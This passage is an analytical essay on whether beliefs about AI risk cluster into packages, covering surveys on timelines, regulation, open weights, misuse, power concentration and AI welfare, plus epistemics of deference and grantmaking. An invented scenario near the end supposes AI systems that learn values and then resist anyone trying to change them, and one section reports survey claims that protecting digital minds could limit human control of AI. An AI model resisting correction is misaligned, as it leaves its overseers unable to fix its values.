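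Recent events allow a test. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. It was still evidence that a government would intervene, but almost no evidence about how hard alignment is. If people became more optimistic about both intervention and alignment afterwards, a general mood would be a plausible explanation, but nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions before and after.

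Views on whether to regulate are a separate matter, because they depend on several facts at once. A rule's benefit is roughly

(risk without the rule) × (share of that risk the rule removes) × (how bad the outcome would be).

Suppose one person puts the risk at 40% and thinks government action would remove a twentieth of it. Another puts the risk at 10% and thinks government action would remove three tenths of it. The first expects regulation to lower the risk by 2 percentage points and the second by 3. So the first person, who is more pessimistic about both alignment and governments, has less reason to favour regulation.

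Someone who distrusts governments can still want a government-imposed pause if they think a simple ban is easier to enforce than subtle rules, or that every alternative is worse. One attendee at the Summit on Existential Security gave the second reason, saying that a pause would be "a heavy lift" but that the plans for proceeding at full speed were fragile.

### Timelines and AI welfare

On AI welfare, a forecast of when AI systems will have experiences should be distinguished from a moral view about how to treat them. The forecast is fairly directly connected to timelines. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create such a system by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, and 89% of respondents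 thought one was unlikely to arrive before AGI.

If digital minds can't come before AGI, their probability by any given date can't exceed AGI's. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 can't coherently give digital minds a 30% chance by then. This limit tends to make forecasts for the two correlate, even if everyone reasons independently.

But AGI may not be a precondition for digital minds. Caviola and Saad caution that the answers may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near and uncertainty about digital minds. Their respondents also judged brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, and such simulations might depend little on the research that produces AGI.

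AI timelines and forecasts of AI experience should correlate more strongly among people who think advanced abilities require subjective experience. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about this requirement in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among researchers for any ability on the list. If both groups reason from these premises, the correlation should be stronger among the public, but the published results don't include it.

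The moral question is less connected to timelines. If AGI is near, deciding how to treat such systems is more urgent, but their suffering doesn't matter more. In Field's survey, views on AI moral status barely correlated with responses to the other statements, including the statement that AGI is too far off to worry about. The pattern also differs between communities. In aog's description of the Epoch scene, concern for AI welfare goes with long timelines, but the few safety researchers in Field's survey gave AI moral status the highest average rating and most strongly rejected the claim that AGI is far off.

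Forecasts also explain little about views on policy here. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between researchers' and the public's median forecasts of when AI will have experiences. Yet 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers. The two groups must differ in their values or in other beliefs, such as how dangerous these systems would be.

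Concern for AI welfare could lead someone towards or away from AI safety work. Caviola and Saad's respondents said that alignment could reduce the need for coercive control and that both fields could use the same tools for understanding AI systems. But they also said that monitoring and shutdowns might harm digital minds, and that protecting those minds might limit people's ability to control AI. They did not agree on which effect would be larger.

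### Easy alignment and opposition to regulation

People who think alignment is easy have less reason to want rules against misaligned AI. They may also hold a belief that supports both opinions, for example that companies profit from controlling their own systems and would suffer much of the harm if they lost control. One participant in a forum exercise on AI forecasts made this argument, thought alignment was very easy, and opposed a pause because they saw no need to buy time.

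The same person was worried about a different catastrophe, in which companies control their AI perfectly, no longer need human workers and lose any incentive to treat people well. Technical alignment research can't prevent that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that dangers from market structure and the distribution of benefits call for competition policy, labour protection and other government action. So someone who thinks alignment is easy has a reason to oppose one kind of regulation and support another.

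Misuse is another reason to regulate AI that doesn't depend on alignment being hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national-security professionals. Of the 42 who completed its cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. The published summary doesn't give their views on alignment, but a person could believe that AI will obey its users and want such rules because some users are criminals.

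In another survey, respondents who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks (Tech Brew, 2025). Among the AI safety leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, however, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk. The two results don't contradict each other, because "inevitable" does not mean "soon", but they make it doubtful that taking AGI seriously leads naturally to either optimism or alarm.

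A survey on "AI regulation" should ask separately about safety tests, limits on dangerous uses and limits on corporate power, because a single question would mix these issues together. If alignment optimists oppose all three equally, their optimism can't fully explain their opposition.

### P(doom) and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for caution because users can remove safety measures and developers can't easily monitor misuse. It concludes that releasing a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, but accepts that releasing weights can have clear benefits, including for safety research.

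Someone whose p(doom) comes mainly from misuse therefore has a good reason to oppose releasing the most dangerous models, while someone who mainly fears that a few companies or states will gain control through AI has a reason to favor release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists, as one benefit of openness, that it spreads the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a small set of powerful countries and labs.

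Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about openness without either being mistaken. Suppose each puts the total at 20%, but one attributes 16 percentage points to misuse and 4 to concentrated power, while the other reverses these figures. Both think that a policy of openness would raise misuse risk by half and halve the risk from concentrated power. Under that policy, the first person's p(doom) would rise to 26% and the second's would fall to 14%.

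For people worried about misalignment, the effect of openness is less clear. Outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, but nobody can make every user install a correction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by "marginal" risk, meaning how much risk a release adds compared with existing alternatives such as closed models. By this standard, a very pessimistic person could still support a release if similar abilities were already available elsewhere.

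No survey seems to have reported how p(doom) correlates with views on open weights. A useful survey would ask for the probability of each kind of catastrophe separately, because the total gives no clear prediction about those views. It would also specify the model's abilities, since few arguments apply equally to a weak model and to one with expert knowledge of viruses.

### Timelines and hawkishness towards China

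A person who expects AGI within a few years may think that whoever leads when it arrives will gain a lasting advantage, and so see it as urgent for the United States to stay ahead of China. Someone who expects AGI in forty years has less reason to care who leads today.

But short timelines also leave less time to make AI safe, and racing could use up what remains. Suppose racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance that one's own country leads and 5 points to the chance of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only for someone who considers catastrophe less than four times as bad as failing to lead. Shorter timelines could raise both figures, so whether to race also depends on how dangerous AI is and what China would do with a lead.

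In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national-security professionals, the median best guess for AGI was 2032. Yet 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The respondents included former senior officials and retired flag officers, whose work gives them good reason to think about rivalry with China. Early dates and doubts about racing were both common, but the published summary doesn't give a correlation between them, so the respondents who expected AGI soonest could have been the most hawkish or the least.

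Observers' impressions of the scenes are mixed as well. The Epoch package combines long timelines with concern about hawkishness, as we would expect if shorter timelines simply went with more hawkish views. But the people seeking a pause also want to stop the race, and one commenter on the summit survey described Anthropic as more positive about racing than the effective altruists around Constellation. These impressions can't establish a correlation in either direction. Researchers would have to ask people separately about timelines, the danger of racing and China's intentions, then test whether timelines still predicted hawkishness among those who agreed on the other two.

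### How the three dangers bear on one another

People who think about AI risk also differ over which danger to put first: misalignment, misuse or concentrated power. The signs that one should expect among estimates of these dangers depend on what people disagree about, as a simple model shows. Let c be a person's probability that very capable AI arrives, and a the probability that such AI obeys whoever controls it. Then

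misalignment risk = c(1 − a)m

misuse risk = c · a · u

concentration risk = c · a · k,

where m, u and k are the chances that each situation ends in catastrophe. Suppose everyone agrees on m, u and k.

If people differ only over a, those who rate misalignment higher will rate misuse and concentrated power lower. An AI that ignores its owner can't carry out the owner's plans. If people differ only over c, all three estimates rise and fall together. If they differ over both, and their views of c and a are unrelated, the covariance between misalignment and misuse risk is proportional to

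σ_c² · ā(1 − ā) − σ_a² · (c̄² + σ_c²),

where c̄ and ā are the average answers and σ_c and σ_a are their standard deviations. Disagreement about capability produces the first term, which makes the estimates rise together. Disagreement about alignment produces the second, which drives them apart. With both averages at one half, the correlations are as follows:

| Spread in views on capability (σ_c) | Spread in views on alignment (σ_a) | r between misalignment and misuse risk |
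|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.61 |

A positive correlation between estimates of misalignment risk and misuse risk therefore doesn't prove that a general factor of doom exists. The correlation would be more suspicious among people who agree about capability, because the model predicts a negative correlation for them. Even then, it could have an innocent explanation if some of them think society is bad at defending itself against any danger.

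The model treats obedience as a single quantity, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show to be too simple. It also matters whom the AI obeys, which they call the alignment target. This could be the users, the developers or everyone whose interests matter morally. An AI that served everyone whose interests matter would not help some people subjugate others. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might obey well enough for someone to commit a single catastrophic act with it, but not reliably enough to rule out an AI takeover. Someone who expects such partial alignment can coherently rate both misalignment and misuse as serious risks.

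Even one training method can have opposing effects. Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malicious user, while training for harmlessness makes it refuse some dangerous requests. But a developer who wanted to seize power could simply leave out the refusals. The expected signs therefore look something like this:

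| If someone becomes more confident that … | Misalignment risk | Misuse by members of the public | Seizure of power by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| very capable AI will come soon | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| AI will do whatever its user wants | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| AI will do what its developer wants, and developers will forbid harmful uses by others | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| the most capable models will have open weights | Unclear | Rises | Falls |
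| governments will respond well | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### How experts rate several dangers

Forecasts for different scenarios support the first row of that table. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to compare slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance with slow progress, and 10% with rapid progress, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about pace, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay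 about the same.

Faster progress in AI capability thus raised forecasts of several dangers, although authoritarian government is not the same as a seizure of power through AI. The medians don't show whether the experts who raised one forecast most also raised the others most.

Saeri and colleagues compared the dangers more directly by asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in late 2025. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming current practices would continue and another assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

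| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, current practices | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

On average, then, experts regarded all three as serious and thought countermeasures would reduce each of them. But averages like these are compatible with any correlation. Suppose half of a group rates misalignment at 30% and misuse at 5%, and the other half does the opposite. Both averages are 17.5%, and the correlation is −1, because the group contains two camps with different priorities. If instead half the group rates both dangers at 30% and the other half rates both at 5%, the averages are the same but the correlation is 1, which looks like a general factor of doom.

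Saeri and colleagues also note that the catastrophes themselves are probably correlated, meaning that one would make another more likely. The experts' *ratings* need not correlate, however, since the experts could all believe this and still give the same estimates as one another.

The data are public, so someone could calculate the missing correlations, but they would need to take some care. Experts rated severity only in fields they said they knew, and between 34 and 163 people answered for each field. Only those who knew about both misalignment and power centralisation could contribute to that correlation, and they may differ from the other experts. The first-round ratings would be best, because participants later saw the group's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Some categories also overlap. For example, "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm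 through either misuse or misalignment, so its correlation with either would come partly from the definitions.

Experts in every field also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. An optimist and a pessimist can choose the same three risks, so general pessimism should have little effect on the answers. But choosing one risk leaves only two other choices. If people picked at random from the 24 risks, someone who had chosen one would choose any particular other risk with a probability of 2 in 23 instead of 3 in 24, which gives a correlation of about −0.04. Only a clearly more negative correlation would suggest separate camps, one most concerned about misuse and the other about concentrated power.

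Priorities differ between professions. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey ranked adversarial misuse first among threats, and 72% put it in their top three. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of AI researchers in a larger survey mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most. More mentioned controlling or aligning advanced AI, and many more were concerned about how people use models outside the lab. The 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry, so existential concern doesn't seem to be particular to either. The researchers gave only their greatest worry, so their answers can't show whether people who fear one danger also fear the others.

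The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders comes closer to connecting these priorities with another belief, when AGI will arrive. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to each danger, on a scale from −2 (fewer) to 2 (more). AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, with 43 of 59 respondents wanting more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

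Shorter timelines could reasonably have this effect, because a growing field may solve alignment if it has enough time. Social influence is also possible. One critic complained that widely read memos by prominent attendees had promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

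The question measured where people would put additional effort, not which danger they considered greater. An attendee could think misalignment the largest danger and still believe it already gets enough attention. One respondent wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national-security agencies would probably handle it, and more on authoritarian states because those agencies were a likely source of that danger. This reasoned ranking of misuse below concentrated power depends as much on who else is working on a problem as on the problem's size.

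### Verdicts on the pairs

Calling a pair of beliefs a likely marker requires a measured correlation that shared premises don't explain, preferably with evidence that the correlation follows group membership. None of these pairs meets that standard. Alignment difficulty and government incompetence would be a good pair to measure because little connects them directly.

| Pair | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
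| Timelines; when AI will have experiences | Reasoned link | Most experts surveyed think digital minds are unlikely before AGI, though the strength of the correlation is unknown |
| Timelines; moral importance of AI welfare | Disputed link | A near date adds urgency but not moral weight, and moral status barely correlated with other views in Field's survey |
| Hard alignment; incompetent governments | No data | Little evidence bears on both, and no survey seems to have measured the correlation |
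| Alignment optimism; opposition to regulation | Disputed link | Easy alignment weakens the case for some rules and strengthens it for others |
| P(doom); opposition to open weights | Disputed link | Openness can increase misuse but reduce concentrated power; no correlation is available |
| Short timelines; hawkishness towards China | Disputed link | A near deadline makes both leadership and safety more urgent; no correlation is available |
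| Misalignment risk; misuse risk | Disputed link | The expected sign is positive if people disagree about capability and negative if they disagree about alignment |
| Misuse risk; concentration risk | Disputed link | Obedient AI can increase both, while open weights increase one and reduce the other |
| Short timelines; more work on misalignment | Disputed link | AI safety leaders' answers fit a reasoned link, but social influence could also contribute |

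## What a person who holds the whole package should conclude

Joshi's advice is meant for people who confidently give the gloomy answer to all nine of Heninger's questions, or the cheerful answer to all nine. Their reason to reconsider grows with the number of unrelated questions, how tightly opinions cluster, and how far apart the clusters are. Someone who holds the same answers tentatively has less reason to reconsider, and someone with a roughly even mix of gloomy and cheerful answers has none. Joshi's argument should trouble a committed AI pessimist or optimist less than it should trouble an American partisan, because the measured correlations among beliefs about AI are mostly modest and several of the nine questions share premises.

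A mixture of answers doesn't show good judgement, though. Joshi imagines Bill, who forms his opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with four conservative and five liberal ones. This argument doesn't apply to Bill, but he is still irrational.

### Ways to moderate

Joshi suggests that partisans could become less confident. They could also look for the evidence that people on the other side have. Abby, who has read only about the harm minimum wages do, would look for research that disputes it. Or partisans could hold a milder version of the same view, for example by favouring a minimum wage of $12 an hour instead of $15. Joshi rules out picking four or five beliefs and reversing them, which would be no better than Bill's method.

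Looking for the other side's evidence is the most useful of these, because only that brings in new information. If a person formed the package from a one-sided selection of evidence, lowering their confidence allows for the bias, while reading more widely can correct it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and has read mainly people who agree would do better to study the strongest argument for 2050 than to lower their probability by ten points.

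This advice resembles the Equal Weight View, but that view applies only to disagreements between equals, and Abby can easily deny that her opponent Claire is her equal. Following the philosopher Adam Elga, Joshi points out that even if Abby sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Claire is wrong about guns, wages and immigration. This may justify Abby in discounting Claire's opinion, but it doesn't explain why people's beliefs fall into two clusters. Joshi argues that Abby needs to explain this whether or not the two sides are equally able or have seen the same evidence.

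### Evidence that could break the tie

In Hedden's model, a person who knows only that two clusters disagree about a question should be about 50% confident in each answer. Hedden lists further evidence that could justify more confidence in one of them.

The direct evidence matters most. Hedden agrees with the philosopher Thomas Kelly that it still counts after people discover they disagree, so someone who has studied the case for short timelines may reasonably stay well above 50%. Joshi is more suspicious of this reasoning. He compares it to that of a father who answers "But just look at my two-year-old" when he hears that most parents think their own two-year-old is the cutest in the world.

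Direct evidence breaks the tie to the extent that a person can assess it independently of whatever produced the package. Another of Joshi's examples helps to show why. You read some statistics about pet therapy in an experiment and conclude that it works. You then learn that the experimenters had primed some participants, most of whom reached your conclusion, while most of the others reached the opposite one. You aren't told whether you were primed. You should now be less confident, however compelling the statistics seem, because the priming may have distorted your sense of what is compelling. You could still reassess the statistics with a method that the priming is unlikely to affect, such as a calculation you chose in advance. Arguments that someone first met inside their own camp, and has only ever discussed there, are harder to assess independently, so they do little to break the tie.

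Even a fair reader faces a lopsided supply of arguments about AI. People who are convinced of the danger may spend years writing about it, while those who find it silly usually work on something else. The published case for worry may therefore be more developed than the case against it, whichever is correct.

Hedden's next tie-breaker is introspection. In the model, people who find that they copied an opinion leader have decisive evidence that they belong to a cluster of followers. Those who find that they thought for themselves have strong but not decisive evidence that they belong to the cluster around the truth.

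Cohen's experiments with welfare plans suggest that the second finding is worth much less than that, since the students didn't notice how far their party had swayed them. As Joshi notes, they did expect other people, especially their ideological adversaries, to be swayed. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the members of a camp copied their views, and that 95% of the independent thinkers and 80% of the copiers sincerely say they worked things out for themselves. Someone who says this has a 54% chance of being right, up from 50%, so saying it is almost no evidence of independence. Someone who admits to copying has an 80% chance of having done so.

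Cohen's students had only just read about the plans, but a researcher who has spent a year on a forecasting model knows more about where the forecast came from. Old notes are better evidence than memory. They can show whether a person held the opinion before joining a group, and whether that person ever changed their mind when their friends did not.

Hedden also suggests using the shape of the cluster as a clue, but an AI researcher can learn little from it because steep clusters can form around either a leader or the truth.

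### Less confidence, in whichever direction

In the simplest version of Hedden's model, opinions form two clusters. If one consists of followers, the other must be the one around the truth. Hedden therefore concludes that someone who discovers that they copied their opinions should become nearly certain of the other cluster's answers.

That conclusion depends on knowing that one of the two clusters surrounds the truth. Hedden allows that the truth cluster may be small and obscure, in which case both visible camps could consist of people who follow a leader. If each camp copied a leader who is right 60% of the time, a follower who learns that the camps disagree should be 50% confident in either answer. To go below 50% on their own camp's answer, the follower needs a reason to think that the other camp is more independent. Pessimists and optimists about AI have both learned a great deal from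 a few prominent writers, so neither camp is obviously more independent.

There is also no special reason to adopt the midpoint between the camps. If one person puts p(doom) at 80% and another at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 40%, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 3%. The argument from clustering gives no reason to prefer one average to the other. In his later paper, Joshi says he does not hold that centrist positions are usually right. He claims only that people who read outside their usual sources will seldom find that their original view was exactly right, and that the new evidence may move them away from the centre.

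Becoming less confident also doesn't always mean lowering p(doom). Someone at 95% would lower it, but a sceptic at 0.1% is extremely confident that nothing terrible will happen, and would have to raise it. If an optimist is sure that alignment will be easy, regulation will do harm and AGI is decades away, and those three opinions have no common premise, they need explaining just as much as a pessimist's do. Cohen's result is a reason to expect each group to find the argument persuasive mainly when it is applied to the others.

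### When only one side moderates

A person might accept all this and still hesitate to moderate their beliefs, because the other side may refuse to moderate theirs. In a later paper that develops an argument by the philosopher Alex Worsnip, Joshi imagines two political groups, the Twisters, who moderate their beliefs when they meet disagreement, and the Stickers, who never do. If everyone then votes according to their beliefs, policy moves towards the Stickers' position, so they gain by refusing to moderate.

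The same could happen in a survey of AI experts. Suppose half of them put p(doom) at 40% and half at 2%, for an average of 21%. If the worried half lower their estimates to 30% and the others don't change theirs, the average falls to 16%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Worsnip's solution is for people to vote according to their "personal take", which is what they think the direct evidence supports before taking anyone's disagreement into account, while believing something more moderate. This works well for surveys, because experts can report a number for both their personal take and their moderated belief, and whoever combines the answers can use the personal takes.

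Joshi shows that this approach stops working when the Twisters go further and read the Stickers' sources. The reading changes their view of the direct evidence, so their personal take becomes more moderate too. They could have refused to read, which would be irrational, or they could keep voting on evidence they know is incomplete. They could also vote strategically, but to do that fairly they would have to know, on every issue, how much the other side had neglected to read. Joshi finds none of these options satisfactory.

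This is a problem for campaigners and voters, but it gives nobody a reason to change their *beliefs*. If worried researchers consider the sceptics' arguments and conclude that p(doom) is 30%, the sceptics' refusal to consider theirs is no evidence that it is 40%.

### Coherent worldviews

One could object that the argument makes it too easy to dismiss people, because anyone whose opinions fit together will look like a partisan.

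Joshi exempts people, such as libertarians and Marxists, whose views plausibly follow from a core principle. The same exemption covers someone who expects short timelines and a fast takeoff because they think AI will soon automate AI research.

A shared premise justifies more confidence in the whole package than independent beliefs would. Suppose a person is 80% sure of a premise and holds five beliefs, each of which is 90% likely if the premise is true and 50% likely if it is false. The person should be 82% confident of each belief. If the beliefs were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.82⁵, or 37%. With the shared premise, it is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or 48%.

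The argument also works poorly against individuals, since any member of a camp may have reached the usual answers independently. Even someone with badly biased sources may know something important. In Joshi's example, Smith has seen Jones hide the murder weapon and refuses to look at any other evidence. The detective should still ask why Smith suspects Jones, even if Jones turns out to be innocent.

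Treating a whole camp as anti-reliable also has a strange consequence. If your opponents were wrong more often than chance, you would have to become less sure of a view when you learned that they shared it. Joshi gives the example of a town where both parties agree that the airport needs more parking. Most people wouldn't take the other party's support as a reason to doubt this, which suggests that they don't really believe their opponents are anti-reliable.

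So a critic who accuses someone of holding a package needs to show more than that the person has a worldview. The critic should name two unconnected beliefs in the package and say how strongly they would correlate if people reasoned well.

### What a hundred people who agree are worth

Agreement among many careful people is weaker evidence for a camp's views if those people would tend to make the same mistakes.

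Suppose that n people estimate some quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ² and average zero, and that any two people's errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For k people with independent errors it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

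If 100 people's errors correlate at 0.3, they are worth 100/30.7, or about three independent opinions.

| Correlation between people's errors (ρ) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A group whose errors correlate at ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions, however large it is. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.05 are therefore better evidence than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3. Partial copying is enough to produce correlations this high. A hundred of Karge's voters who follow their leader only half the time are worth about four independent voters.

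Here ρ is the correlation between *people* on one question, whereas surveys of AI opinion report correlations between *questions*. Either can be high while the other is zero. Suppose each person's gloominess is unrelated to anyone else's. Gloomy people give gloomy answers to everything, so the questions correlate strongly, but people's errors on any one question tend to cancel, and a thousand people provide a thousand independent opinions. Now suppose everyone relies heavily on one report about timelines and on another, unrelated report about regulation. They share whatever mistakes each report contains, so ρ is high on both questions. But people who depart from the first report are no more likely than others to depart from the second, so a survey would find no correlation between the questions.

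Correlated answers are thus a hint that people may be copying one another, but nobody can substitute a survey's r for ρ in the formula. To estimate ρ, researchers would need many forecasts with known outcomes to see whether the same people missed in the same direction.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by saying which of their beliefs they borrowed. The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests wording for this, such as saying that you put your own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, or that you defer to a named researcher who seems to have thought most about timelines. A listener who hears three people name the same researcher can then count them as one opinion.

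### Taking the package apart

A person who wants to follow Heninger's advice and answer each question separately could proceed as follows:

1. Write down a probability for each answer, with the direct evidence for it and the name of anyone whose judgement it relies on. Leave p(doom) until the end.
2. Write down every link between two answers that seems real, and how strong it is. For instance, "fast takeoff is 60% likely if AGI comes soon and 40% likely if it comes late". Many of the 36 pairs should stay blank.
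3. Work out how likely each combination is, estimate the danger in each, and add up.

The last step can change the result a good deal. In this invented example, a person gives even odds on each of three questions. They accept the link between timelines and takeoff just mentioned but see no link between either and alignment difficulty.

| Future | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to p(doom) |
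|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, AGI soon, fast takeoff | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| Alignment hard, AGI soon, slow takeoff | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Alignment hard, AGI late, fast takeoff | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Alignment hard, AGI late, slow takeoff | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Alignment easy, whatever the rest | 50% | 2% | 1.0 point |

The total is 17.5%. Another person also gives even odds on each question, but imagines only two futures, one with every gloomy answer and one with every cheerful answer. That person's p(doom) is half of 60% plus half of 2%, or 31%. The two people agree on the odds for each question and on how dangerous each future would be, but their totals differ by 13.5 points because the second person treats the answers as perfectly correlated. If that person can give reasons for the correlation, 31% is a justified estimate.

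Heninger's exercise of writing a future to fit nine randomly chosen answers is a way to find links between the answers that a person has missed or only imagined. Of the 512 possible combinations, 492 (96%) differ from both the all-gloomy and the all-cheerful package in at least two answers, so tossing a coin for each answer will nearly always produce a future that neither camp discusses much.

Suppose the coin flips produce these answers: AGI comes late, takeoff is fast, values are fragile, teaching values to an AI is easy, making it corrigible is hard, simple failures come first, extinction is unlikely even if nobody solves alignment, good governance is hard to design, and it is easy to enforce. It is not hard to find a story that fits them all, even though they look like a jumble. Progress is slow for decades until a new algorithm speeds everything up. The systems readily learn values from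 human writing, then resist anyone who tries to change them. Early models resist in small ways that do little harm and alert people to the problem. The values they keep are slightly wrong, so humanity survives, but the world loses much of what made it worth living in. Governments struggle to decide what to regulate, but can easily enforce whatever they choose because only a few factories make the necessary chips.

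That story shows that an AI could be easy to teach and hard to correct, a combination that a general pessimist or optimist would not choose. It doesn't show that this future is likely. A fluent writer can make almost any combination sound reasonable, and if the nine questions were independent and each had two equally likely answers, any one combination would have a probability of only 0.2%. A failed attempt may be more instructive, because the writer should be able to say which two answers conflict and can add that link to the list. If a story works easily but the writer's own probabilities make the combination practically impossible, the writer has probably assumed a connection they can't defend.

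### Money divided between worldviews

Some philanthropists deliberately divide their money between packages. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, did so. It defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, and calls the beliefs in such a set "sometimes very difficult to disentangle".

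Diminishing returns are part of the case for splitting money across worldviews. Karnofsky guessed that in some causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard grant does five units of good under the best and one unit under each of the others. At that rate, ten grants to the best would do 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while one grant to each would do 5 + 9 = 14.

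Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so its choice of categories matters. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving says they differ in their moral priorities, theories of how change happens and the kinds of evidence they rely on. Its main argument for dividing money between them is that there may be no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with the long-term future.

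That argument is reasonable for moral values but not for packages of beliefs about AI, because timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are questions of fact, and a funder can assign probabilities to the answers. Suppose a funder splits its AI budget between a worldview in which AGI comes soon and alignment is hard, and one in which AGI comes late and alignment is easy. A ten-year programme to train alignment theorists is most valuable if AGI comes late and alignment is hard. Advocates of the first worldview think the programme will finish too late, and advocates of the second think nobody needs it. If both answers to each question are equally likely and the questions are independent, the funder has neglected a future with a 25% probability.

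Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets cause another kind of waste. If every cause gets the same sum each year, the value of the last dollar will vary from cause to cause and from year to year. Suppose a misuse fund has excellent projects this year and poor ones next year, and a misalignment fund has the reverse. Both would do better if the misalignment fund lent the misuse fund money for a year. Sempere adds that finding such exchanges takes serious work comparing causes, and that more elaborate schemes in which the worldviews trade with one another could probably fix the problem.

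Someone dividing money between claims has to ask which of them each project depends on. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* programme supports new projects that it expects to be particularly valuable if timelines are short. A person can support such a project without accepting the other beliefs that people with short timelines tend to hold.

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a post by an individual grantmaker, presents a much more unified view. Its author thinks that misaligned superintelligence is the default outcome and would almost certainly be catastrophic given current alignment theory, and so mostly declines to fund tests of dangerous abilities, research into how models work internally, or methods for controlling untrusted AI. These positions depend on each other less than this suggests, because the author has a separate reason for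 most exclusions. For example, understanding models may help developers make them more powerful before it helps anyone align them. The author also wants to fund preparation for longer timelines, which would include something like the ten-year programme.

Specialising in this way makes sense for someone who mostly gives grants below $50,000, and Coefficient Giving also thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. Many specialised donors together could cover more possible futures than a single large one, as long as they formed their views separately. If they all defer to the same few people, they will overlook the same projects. A commenter on the grantmaker's post argues that donors who look for neglected projects and ignore other people's judgement will pick too many that others rejected for good reasons, while donors who defer too much will count the same evidence twice.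 The commenter knows of no rule that avoids both mistakes, and thinks each donor has to work out how much to defer.
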